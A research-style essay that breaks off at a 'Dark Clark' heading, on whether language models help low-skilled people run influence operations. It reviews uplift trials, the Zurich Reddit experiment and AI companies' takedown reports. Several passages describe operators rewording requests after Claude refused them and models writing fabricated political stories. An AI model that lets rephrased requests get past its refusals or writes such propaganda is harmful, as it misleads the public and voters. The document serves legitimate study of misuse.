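Suppose researchers recruit 80 people who have never run a campaign and randomly split them into two groups. Everyone has a week and up to $100 to plan and build an operation that turns the residents of an invented town against a new bus lane. The first group can use web search and anything they find through it, such as templates and free translation tools. The second group can also use a language model. Experts score the operations without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' average scores is the estimate of uplift.

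Random assignment matters because people who choose to use chatbots may also be more motivated or better with computers. A simple comparison of users and non-users would mix the effects of these advantages with the model's effect. Blind grading keeps graders' opinions of AI from affecting the scores, but blinding would be difficult here because experienced graders may recognize a chatbot's prose. Researchers could test the blinding by asking graders to guess which group each operation came from and checking whether they do better than chance.

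Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether language models help people run influence operations. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and one general web search in early December 2026 found none. Three searches could easily miss one, but *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also names none. It reports interviews with 16 researchers about 16 studies of how access to AI changes human performance in biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, medicine, social science and other fields. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons, so a company or government may have run a trial on influence operations privately.

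### Biological trials as a model

Biology was the most common subject in those interviews. Of the seven AI companies the Future of Life Institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind, and that trial was about biological weapons.

In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten contractors spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Outside experts graded the plans on a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Nobody tried to carry out the plans. A similar trial for propaganda would be quick and cheap, but a good plan achieves little if the platform removes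 the accounts on the first day.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest trial in which novices did the practical work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks in a laboratory. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%), even though models from the same period outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge.

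The trial could have missed a large effect because there were so few successes, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Still, there is a large gap between test scores and human performance. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Asking people whether AI would help them run a propaganda campaign is therefore a poor substitute for a trial.

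Some of the gap came from bad advice from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reexamined a task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, only 29 ended up using materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

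Novices have gained much more on work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. But the models often did better alone than novices did using them.

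The operator in an influence operation works at a screen, but success depends on how platforms and readers respond, which a model doesn't control. A trial might therefore find a large uplift in the quality of the posts but a small one in their reach.

In the largest planning trial, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 participants without expert knowledge to each plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group had only the internet, and another had a model from the start. A third group planned with the internet alone, then revised its plans with the model on a second day.

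This design measures the effect of help with starting a plan separately from the effect of help with improving one, and for at least one type of weapon the two effects went in opposite directions. A propaganda trial could use it to compare how a model affects a complete beginner and someone whose campaign is already failing. But only the group that revised its plans had a second day, so some of its improvement may have come from the extra time.

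Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, but the trial confirmed a material uplift for only one of the four types. A model can evidently give expert-level instructions without making a novice's plan much better than one written with a search engine.

### Lay writers with and without AI

Some experiments have tested people on writing, which is a small part of an influence operation. Röttger and colleagues had people write political paragraphs with and without AI, and measured whether the paragraphs changed readers' minds. The paragraphs written with AI moved opinions 1.41 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the paragraphs people wrote alone. This gain is modest compared with the effects of whole conversations with a chatbot.

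Weaker writers probably gained the most. The persuasive advantage was 2.87 points where AI had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer, and was not significant where it had changed them little. AI had changed impressions of weak writers most, which suggests that it also adds most to their persuasiveness, though this is an inference because weak and strong writers were not compared directly. The pattern also appears outside politics. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reports a randomized experiment with more than 1,000 students in which ChatGPT helped close an expertise gap on a university assignment.

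AI also made the writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated. This hardly matters for a single letter to a newspaper, but an operator running a hundred personas needs them to sound like different people, and would have to know enough to ask the model for variety.

Operators who use AI may struggle to sound like a real person even when they run only one persona. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), lay people wrote replies to vaccine-skeptical posts. Those who wrote with AI rated their own replies as more effective, but less authentic in tone, than those who wrote alone rated theirs. These ratings may partly reflect the writers' faith in AI, and readers might have judged the replies differently.

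Few experiments on deception include people using a model, which is the group that matters here. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) had either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet steer quiz takers toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. It did not test humans using Claude.

In *Sword and Shield* (2025), 25 people in five groups played a game in which some of them secretly spread disinformation, with a chatbot available to help. Its usefulness varied widely. One player used social skill to persuade the group to accept the chatbot's disinformation, chatting informally and telling personal stories. With so few players, the results are useful only for deciding what to look for in a larger trial.

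The closest thing to a trial of a whole operation was Capture the Narrative, a student competition run by the University of New South Wales (UNSW). UNSW's *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025) describes how participants built bots to influence a fictional country's election on a closed social network with thousands of AI-generated users. daily.dev's *Wargame exercise shows how social media manipulation works* reports that more than 270 students from 18 universities took part, with budgets of no more than 100 Australian dollars. Their bots shifted the simulated vote by 1.8 percentage points, enough to change the winner.

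That is a large result for so little money, but the voters were simulated and the students could build bots, which many low-skilled actors cannot do. The competition also asked every team to use bots, so there were no teams working by hand to compare against, and no way to tell how much of the 1.8 points came from AI.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial with too few people can miss a real uplift. Suppose experts score each operation on a 32-point rubric like the one Anthropic uses for its simulated campaigns, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 6, so roughly two thirds of people score within 6 points of their group's average. This spread is an assumption, since Anthropic's published scores are for models.

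By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With equal groups, the smallest gap they can reliably detect is approximately:

gap = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 / people per group)

For ten people per group, this is 2.8 × 6 × √0.2, or about 7.5 points.

| People per group | Smallest gap reliably detected (points out of 32) |
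|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 5.3 |
| 36 | 4.0 |
| 56 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.4 |

The formula gives a slightly low figure for small groups, and an exact calculation for ten people gives nearly 8 points. If the model really added 4 points, a trial of that size would miss the effect about seven times in ten. Any significant effect it did find would be exaggerated, because with this spread only a measured gap of about 5.6 points or more would count as significant. Groups the size of Anthropic's are large enough to detect a dramatic uplift, but a null result from them would be very weak evidence against a smaller one.

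The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed spread. Detecting a 4-point gap would take about 9 people per group if the standard deviation were 3, and about 80 if it were 9. Gupta and colleagues treat an increase of 10% of the scale as large enough to matter. Here that is 3.2 points, and detecting it requires 56 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false finding for novel claims, which raises the number needed to detect 4 points from 36 to 60 per group.

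*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports a cybersecurity trial in which novices completed 39 phases of a simulated attack with a model and 32 without one. The 22% increase was not statistically significant.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how people use AI instead of statistical power. Watching ten novices closely could reveal that most of them give up when a platform asks for a phone number, which an average score would hide. But policymakers can't learn from a description whether a model raises that score by one point or ten. A large trial could record both, though it would be more work for the researchers.

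### Choices in designing the trial

A trial that also tests experts can show how close a model brings novices to expert performance. A rise in novices' scores from 8 points to 14 nearly closes the gap if experts score 15, but not if they score 28. Real propagandists are unlikely to volunteer, so the experts would probably be campaign consultants, marketing staff or investigators who study influence operations. Giving a model to half of the experts would also show whether it helps novices more than experts. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, skilled attackers completed 6% fewer phases with a model, though this difference could be due to chance.

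Keeping AI away from the control group takes more than blocking it on their computers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, points out that people may use a chatbot after hours or share what they learn with each other. In the eight-week laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally. A propaganda trial would be harder to police than a laboratory one, because anyone can write a week's posts at home on a phone. The researchers would probably have to supply the computers and supervise the sessions, which would make a long campaign expensive.

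The operations would have to run on a closed platform, since releasing 80 deceptive campaigns on Facebook would be unethical. The researchers could recruit real people as users or simulate them at lower cost. A team at the University of Southern California put AI bots and college students on a private server to discuss a fictional ballot measure. An invented issue avoids misleading anyone about a real vote, but people may be easier to sway on a subject they have never thought about. The platform should also remove suspicious accounts and carry enough other content that users could ignore the operation. Without these obstacles, which a model does least to overcome, the trial would overstate the model's uplift.

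Informed consent is difficult because warning people about a particular deception may spoil the test. Hackenburg and colleagues got informed consent from everyone in their persuasion experiments but did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A trial of influence operations could similarly ask users to agree in advance that some accounts may mislead them, then identify those accounts afterward. The operators also need protection, because they would spend a week learning to deceive people and some might become good at it.

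A trial's result could depend on which outcome it measures. Expert graders may reward polished writing, which is where a model helps most. UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025) says that teams earned points for engagement on the platform, but a team can attract plenty of engagement without winning a vote. For a low-skilled actor, the most informative main outcome would be the number of real users who chose to read the operation's posts. A survey a few weeks later could then test whether any of them had changed their minds.

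Whichever outcome a trial measures, the task must be neither too easy nor too hard. Anthropic found no uplift in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, but everyone in it did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. In the later trial of 153 people, almost everyone failed the core tasks. A trial of influence operations could easily be too hard as well, since most new accounts attract hardly any readers. If nearly all the operations in both groups reached nobody, the trial would provide little evidence about what the model added, so the researchers should first try the task on a few novices and adjust it.

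## Field studies of AI content on live platforms

Researchers can also study AI content on live platforms, where it meets real platform defenses and uninterested readers. But they usually can't control who gets a language model or when, and they may not know what else an operator changed when adopting one.

### A Russian-linked news site adopts a language model

DC Weekly posed as an American news site, using an off-the-shelf design and fictitious journalists. It belonged to a Russian influence operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. The operators used it to make fabricated stories look like independent reporting. One story claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

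*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, compares the site before and after its operators started using AI. The researchers downloaded almost everything on the site before it was exposed and analyzed the 22,889 articles it had published between April and November 2023.

They dated the switch to September 20. Until then, they could trace every article to another website, usually The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, or RT, a Russian state outlet. The operators had copied the text and changed little except the name of the source. From September 20, searches for the articles' wording found no matches, although many articles still shared their facts, quotations and pictures with a story published elsewhere that day. One article from September 20 carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

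After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase.

The site's subjects also changed between June and October. An automated classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 for whether it mentioned guns and, separately, crime. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and both increases remained after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their measure, which rose from 0.29 to 0.45, is an average of the topic diversity within each article. A site that covered a hundred subjects in a hundred single-subject articles would score zero. The operators'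 choice of sources is better evidence of breadth. They began to use stories from Fox News and more of the Russian state media, which the model could translate and rewrite with the desired slant.

To test whether the switch had lowered quality, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Respondents rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Both sets of articles substantially increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and respondents found the site equally credible in both periods. Because the older articles were copied from other outlets, the test compared the model's rewriting with the work of those outlets' writers. The model did well, but ten articles from each period is a small sample.

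#### What else changed in September 2023

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes around the same time. The operators may have hired staff or received more money. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave news sites more to publish. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other changes within the operation. A comparison with a similar site that never adopted AI would have helped. If that site's output had also risen that autumn, the news would be a likelier explanation than the model.

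The rise in output is also a little puzzling, because the operators could already produce articles very quickly by copying and pasting. AI may have increased output partly by helping them choose stories. Notes that the model left in some articles show that it was scoring news items for importance, and automating that selection could have saved more time than automating the writing.

These operators were also experienced. Their network was already placing stories in media in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt, and after the exposure it quickly set up several similar sites. The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a busy newsroom, while the stories that spread were fabrications the operators had carefully prepared. The study did not measure readership. A beginner with the same model could have filled a website just as quickly, but would not have had the contacts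 and channels that spread the yacht story.

#### The standard of later sites

Some experienced operators barely check what their models write. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to CopyCop, a pro-Russian network that rewrites news with AI. They found leaked instructions or similar leftover text in 238 articles (9%) across 50 of the sites. One article contained a checklist of the model's ten instructions, which included condemning President Macron, speaking well of Putin and not mentioning other media. Others included a claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience, or switched into English.

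The articles also had little substance. Quotations appeared in 11% of their sentences, compared with 32% in French press articles on similar subjects. Almost one in ten shared more than half of its sentences with another article in the collection.

An amateur could probably now publish material about as good as some of what a state-linked network publishes. This may be the most direct evidence of uplift in these studies, but Icard and colleagues didn't measure who reads such material.

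Professionals seem to value the same savings in labor. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in a working paper also called *Generative Propaganda*, studied influencers, consultants and advertisers in India and people who counter propaganda in Taiwan. They found that AI was useful for working across languages and formats and for evading detection. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because hiding it carried legal and reputational risks.

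### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Change My View, the Reddit debating forum Olejnik used to test small models. Original posters on the forum award a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider or modify their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft written before the experiment ended, reports how often the AI's comments earned deltas.

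The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI:

| Who wrote the comment | What the writer had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | The post, plus guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | Only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | The post, plus training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
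| Human commenters | Whatever they knew | 2.7% | 2–3% |

For each post, the software wrote 16 replies and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the winner wasn't harmful, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The generic AI had a higher success rate than about 98% of the forum's regular commenters. Guessing the poster's personal details made no clear difference, in line with the small effect of personalization in the British experiments. Training on past successes seems to have made the comments worse. The simplest version therefore did about as well as any, which would help an operator without technical skill. But even the generic AI relied on the tournament, the posting software and a human checker. The researchers didn't test pasting the post into a chatbot and using the first reply, as a beginner probably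 would.

#### Reasons to doubt the size of the advantage

The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded the 583 that were later deleted, so the percentages are based on the remaining 478. They don't specify whether they treated the human comments the same way. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That is less than half the rate for the generic AI, but still almost three times the human rate. The 7.7% rate isn't strictly comparable with the draft's, because the 1,783 comments include some that the draft's analysis left out.

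The AI could also lie about itself, an advantage that has little to do with language models. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release. The accounts claimed a personal identity in 43% of the comments and appealed to first-hand experience in 65%. Accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

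Most human commenters presumably don't invent a trauma to win an argument, but a human propagandist would. To measure uplift to an influence operation, the AI should therefore be compared with a person who lies as freely as it did, who might earn far more deltas than the average commenter. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether the invented identities made comments more successful, so it isn't clear how much of the gap those identities explain.

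#### Why a debating forum favors the persuader

People who post on Change My View have asked strangers to argue with them. The rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post, and posters are expected to engage with the replies. An operator on the forum therefore has a willing audience without having to recruit one. By contrast, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the Yale researchers' advertisement exchanged at least two messages with their chatbot.

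A delta is also easier to earn than a lasting change of mind. Someone can award one after conceding a single point, and nobody asked the posters weeks later whether they still held their new view. These conditions help human commenters too, so they don't explain why the AI did better. But they do make 17% far too high a success rate to expect from a political comment under a football video.

The experiment also offers some evidence on detection. The researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that the comments were AI-generated. However, when the moderators told users about the experiment, they listed 13 of the 33 or 34 accounts as still active and said Reddit had already removed the others for breaking its terms of service. The researchers could replace lost accounts or carry on with the rest, but a beginner with three accounts might have had to start again.

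#### Consent and the fate of the paper

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and wrote in *META*, their announcement to users, that they would have refused permission (CMV Mod Team, 2025). According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to the model that profiled users included the false statement that those users had given informed consent.

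The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It initially defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers then decided not to publish. Retraction Watch preserved a copy of the draft in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) after public access to the original ended.

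The episode makes a repeat of the experiment unlikely, at least by a university. Researchers will lose evidence as a result, but the moderators had good reason to object. The researchers could have looked for a forum willing to host the test.

### The fox8 botnet and later AI-run accounts

In 2023, researchers could find some AI-run accounts by searching for ChatGPT refusals that careless operators had posted. These refusals often began with a phrase such as "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, about three quarters were probably people discussing or sharing ChatGPT's replies.

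Some of the remaining accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites, one of which was called fox8.news. The researchers collected every account that linked to any of these sites and identified 1,140 that seemed to belong to one network. The accounts used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The websites copied articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software, so the motive was probably money.

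On average, each account had 74 followers, about 14 of which were other accounts in the network. The remaining 60 could have been people or unrelated bots. Yang and Menczer didn't measure how many people read the posts.

The accounts were still hard to detect by other means. Botometer, a tool for identifying automated Twitter accounts, rated almost all of them as human. OpenAI's text detector did better in a controlled test, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. The researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. More recently, *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that detectors trained on realistic imitations of users' own posts were substantially more accurate at identifying real AI-powered bots.

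The operator of fox8 was careless about text but fairly competent at everything else, so fox8 is a poor example of a beginner using AI. A simple filter for a few phrases would have hidden it. But most of its accounts were more than seven years old, so the operator had probably bought or stockpiled them, and someone had programmed more than a thousand accounts to post, reply and follow one another.

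A more recent case, on a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, shows how much one person can post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces four accounts to a single human controller. These accounts, 0.02% of the platform's users, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the total. But Moltbook was built for automated accounts to interact with each other, so the operator did not have to get past bot defenses or find human readers, the two main obstacles on an ordinary platform.

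### AI-written news sites and advertising money

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts what it calls AI content farms. These sites publish a significant amount of AI-written material without disclosing it and appear to be written by people. Some owners want to spread propaganda, while others want advertising income.

The first count of AI-generated news sites, in spring 2023, found 49, and the figure reached 125 within weeks, according to MediaPost's *AI-generated news sites more than double*. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, had counted 3,006 by March 17, 2026.

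The growth is real, but it has been measured less reliably than these figures suggest. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, the first count relied on searches for typical chatbot phrases, which would miss sites whose owners removed those phrases. NewsGuard now uses detection software and has analysts check the results. It estimates growth at 300 to 500 sites a month, but the total has slightly more than doubled in a year, which implies an average of about 130 a month. Either growth has recently accelerated or the new software is finding older sites.

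Estimates for the whole web are much higher. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes two studies by Graphite, a company that helps websites rank well in search results. The first estimated that 52% of English-language articles were mostly AI-generated, and a repeat in early 2026 with an additional detector put the figure at 50%. Most of this material is presumably not propaganda, but sites that specialize in disinformation did adopt AI quickly. Hanley and Durumeric, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that between January 2022 and May 2023 the number of machine-written articles rose by 57% on mainstream sites and 474% on disinformation sites. These are growth rates, so either group could have published more machine-written articles overall.

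Sites run for advertising money are useful evidence here even though many aren't influence operations. Their owners may not care what visitors believe, but they need some of the same skills as a small propagandist and have a reason to keep costs down. Suppose advertisers pay $2 for every thousand page views. A site that costs $2,000 a month because it pays writers needs a million views a month to break even. If a chatbot reduces the cost to $20, the site needs 10,000, or about 330 a day. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI can make sites with few visitors worth running, so the number of sites can grow rapidly without much growth in readership.

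The number of sites is also a poor guide to how many people run them. The French advertising agency that Anthropic caught had about 70, and CopyCop had at least 84 in French alone. NewsGuard's 3,006 sites would belong to 43 operators if each ran 70, but to thousands of newcomers if every site had a different owner. A count of websites therefore can't show whether AI is bringing in amateurs.

### The beginners these studies miss

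DC Weekly attracted attention because some of its stories spread, and fox8 because it posted error messages. Studying only operations that get noticed therefore biases the evidence in two directions. Successful operations make AI look more useful than it is for most people who try it, and careless ones make its users look less capable than they are. Both studies would probably miss an amateur whose ten accounts disappear within a week, or one who runs a single believable persona for a year.

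The Zurich researchers avoided part of this problem by recording their failures as well as their successes. But they were academics with custom software, so their results are better evidence of what a language model can write than of what a beginner can organize.

A platform could run a much better study with data it already has. It could follow a random sample of new accounts from their first day and record which ones belong to covert campaigns, which use AI and how many real people read their posts. Even then, operators who chose to use AI might differ in other ways from those who didn't. A stronger study would compare small operators in two similar countries when a capable chatbot becomes available in only one of them, although cheap access to open-weight models now makes such a clear difference in access to AI hard to find.

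## Operations that AI companies have detected

AI companies can see what operators asked a model to do, sometimes before the operators had published anything. Platforms and outside researchers lack this record. Anthropic and OpenAI investigate suspicious users, ban those they believe are running influence operations, and publish reports on some of the cases. Unlike the simulated campaigns, the reported operations involve real operators on real platforms. But access to a model wasn't randomly assigned, and the companies can't directly track the content once it leaves the chat.

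### OpenAI's cases since 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI reported five operations that had used its models, mostly to write social media posts and comments. None scored higher than Category Two on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. One was Spamouflage, a Chinese network that also used OpenAI's models to debug code and research social media activity. Stoic, an Israeli company, ran another. KQED reports that it used AI to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X and to invent biographies for its fake accounts. All five operations mixed AI-written material with human work. Meta had recently also found that fake activity on its own platforms had limited reach, according to The Record.

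Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and by then worked at OpenAI, said that AI gave these operators more material and better translations but did not solve their main problem, distribution. Many later cases fit that description. OpenAI (2025) found that typical posts by Storm-2035, an Iranian operation whose accounts posed as Latinos, got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. In June 2026 the company reported a campaign of Chinese origin against American data centers. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, it put the campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale.

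Later evidence has undermined some of the ratings. In October 2024 OpenAI placed a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because several British websites appeared to have agreed to share its material. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged. The operators had misled the investigators about their reach, though they had not necessarily misled the public.

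Invented partnerships appeared again in August 2026, in a Russian campaign to promote a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the ChatGPT accounts behind the promotion. The institute's website listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, most of the campaign's posts got few views, and OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

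Graphika, which is not an AI company, found similar weaknesses in the operations it studied in *Cheap Tricks*, including the flowery summaries and ungrammatical American personas described earlier. Graphika studies what networks publish, so it can also find operators who use models that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic runs. Its agreement with the companies is therefore more informative than another report from either of them.

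### Two people working alone

In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations, most of them run by governments, political parties or companies. Two appear to be the work of one person each, which makes them the closest of the nine to operations by low-skilled actors.

The first operation was in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh. The operator produced false news in Bengali to support the Awami League, the party that lost power after the 2024 uprising. A custom program sent Claude requests in fixed batches, and each batch returned 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, equal to about 100 batches. The operator used 29 Claude accounts.

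Claude could not make pictures, so the operator probably took the descriptions to another company's model. The operator then turned the stories into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. A second program scheduled uploads to YouTube well in advance. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

This person already spoke the audience's language and knew its grievances. It is less clear whether they could also program, because Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the software. The amount of uplift depends partly on this. If a chatbot wrote the programs, AI may have supplied a technical skill the operator lacked and needed. If the operator wrote them, Claude mainly saved time. If inventing a story by hand takes half an hour, the 300 stories would have taken 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, which is a lot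 for one person but not impossible.

Anthropic found videos matching the operation's output on several channels across all three platforms. It could not identify the channels that published the whole output and found no evidence that the material reached an audience beyond them.

The second operator was a marketer in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts made to look like spontaneous public comment. Many praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The marketer supplied the subjects, arguments, hashtags and often drafts, and used Claude to make the posts sound more natural.

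The marketer also used this method to advertise shops and other retail brands. He or she therefore already knew how to write short promotional messages and organize their release, and needed the model mostly to produce more of them and polish the wording. Anthropic put the political campaign in Category One, finding that it stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

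Refusals do not seem to have hindered either operator much. Anthropic mentions none in these two cases, although it describes refusals in others. The Kenyan requests would have looked like ordinary marketing. That explanation fits the Bangladeshi requests less well because the program that sent them had "fake news" in its name, although Claude may never have seen the name. Claude scored high on Anthropic's election tests but still wrote hundreds of false political stories for a persistent user, though the accounts may have used older models than the ones tested.

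In one of the nine operations, someone was preparing a course to teach their workflow to others. Anthropic doesn't specify which operation, but such a course could matter more than the operation itself, because following instructions to run a copy of a system like the Bangladeshi one takes much less skill than setting it up.

### Influence sold as a service

A person with money but no relevant skills can hire a company to run an influence campaign. Anthropic's report includes two such companies, both established businesses that also do other work.

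LKM Company, the French advertising agency with about 70 invented news sites, used Claude to write original articles and slanted versions of real journalists' work. The model sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. It also added politics to nonpolitical stories. The agency paired the sites with about 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others that commented on their posts.

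LKM already knew how to build websites and make them rank well in search results. It presumably lacked a staff who could write in about 20 languages, and the model helped most by doing that writing. Of LKM's 8,913 articles, 318 concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo and generally favored its government. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had an interest in the country's conflict with Rwanda, but it could not establish who was paying. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two because the material appeared on several platforms but did not spread beyond the agency's own network.

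The Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a more complete product. It used Claude to build software that combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The company also used Claude to build and run the network of about 1,000 fake accounts, rewrite news for a site called Malaysia Pulse, and prepare dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude refused some requests, including one for a dossier it had identified as political defamation, the operators reworded them and continued.

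BBS was a technology company, so it probably already had programmers, and a coding model would have made them faster. The company's own dashboards recorded millions of views for one Malaysian official, but its product was designed to manufacture views. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no breakout and rated the campaign Category Two.

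The low-skilled actor in such a sale may be the customer. AI reduces the seller's costs, and competition could lead sellers to pass on some of the savings, so that a local politician could afford a campaign that was previously too expensive. The 2023 forecast was that cheaper writing would favor firms like these. But customers could hire propagandists long before chatbots existed, so the uplift to a customer is only the improvement in price or quality. Anthropic gives no prices, and neither of these campaigns attracted much of an audience.

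An inexperienced customer is also easy to cheat. BBS advertised a "military-grade" system in its documents, and a buyer who saw millions of views on its dashboard might not realize that BBS had produced those views itself. BBS also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

### Operations with access to real outlets

The operations with the highest ratings used distribution channels that chatbots had not created. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator supplied scripts and stories to Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital, Bangui. Investigators from All Eyes on Wagner reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, created and funded the station in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. The operation's material also went out through Telegram channels and local news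 outlets.

Claude turned the operator's talking points into scripts, posts and graphics, and wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It refused a request to name real people as militants, which was intended to provoke the security forces to act against them. The operator then switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four and linked the operator to Politology, an organization that took over part of Wagner's influence work.

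OpenAI's largest case may involve the same organization. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific group but found evidence of connections to Politology (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

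#### Dark Clark

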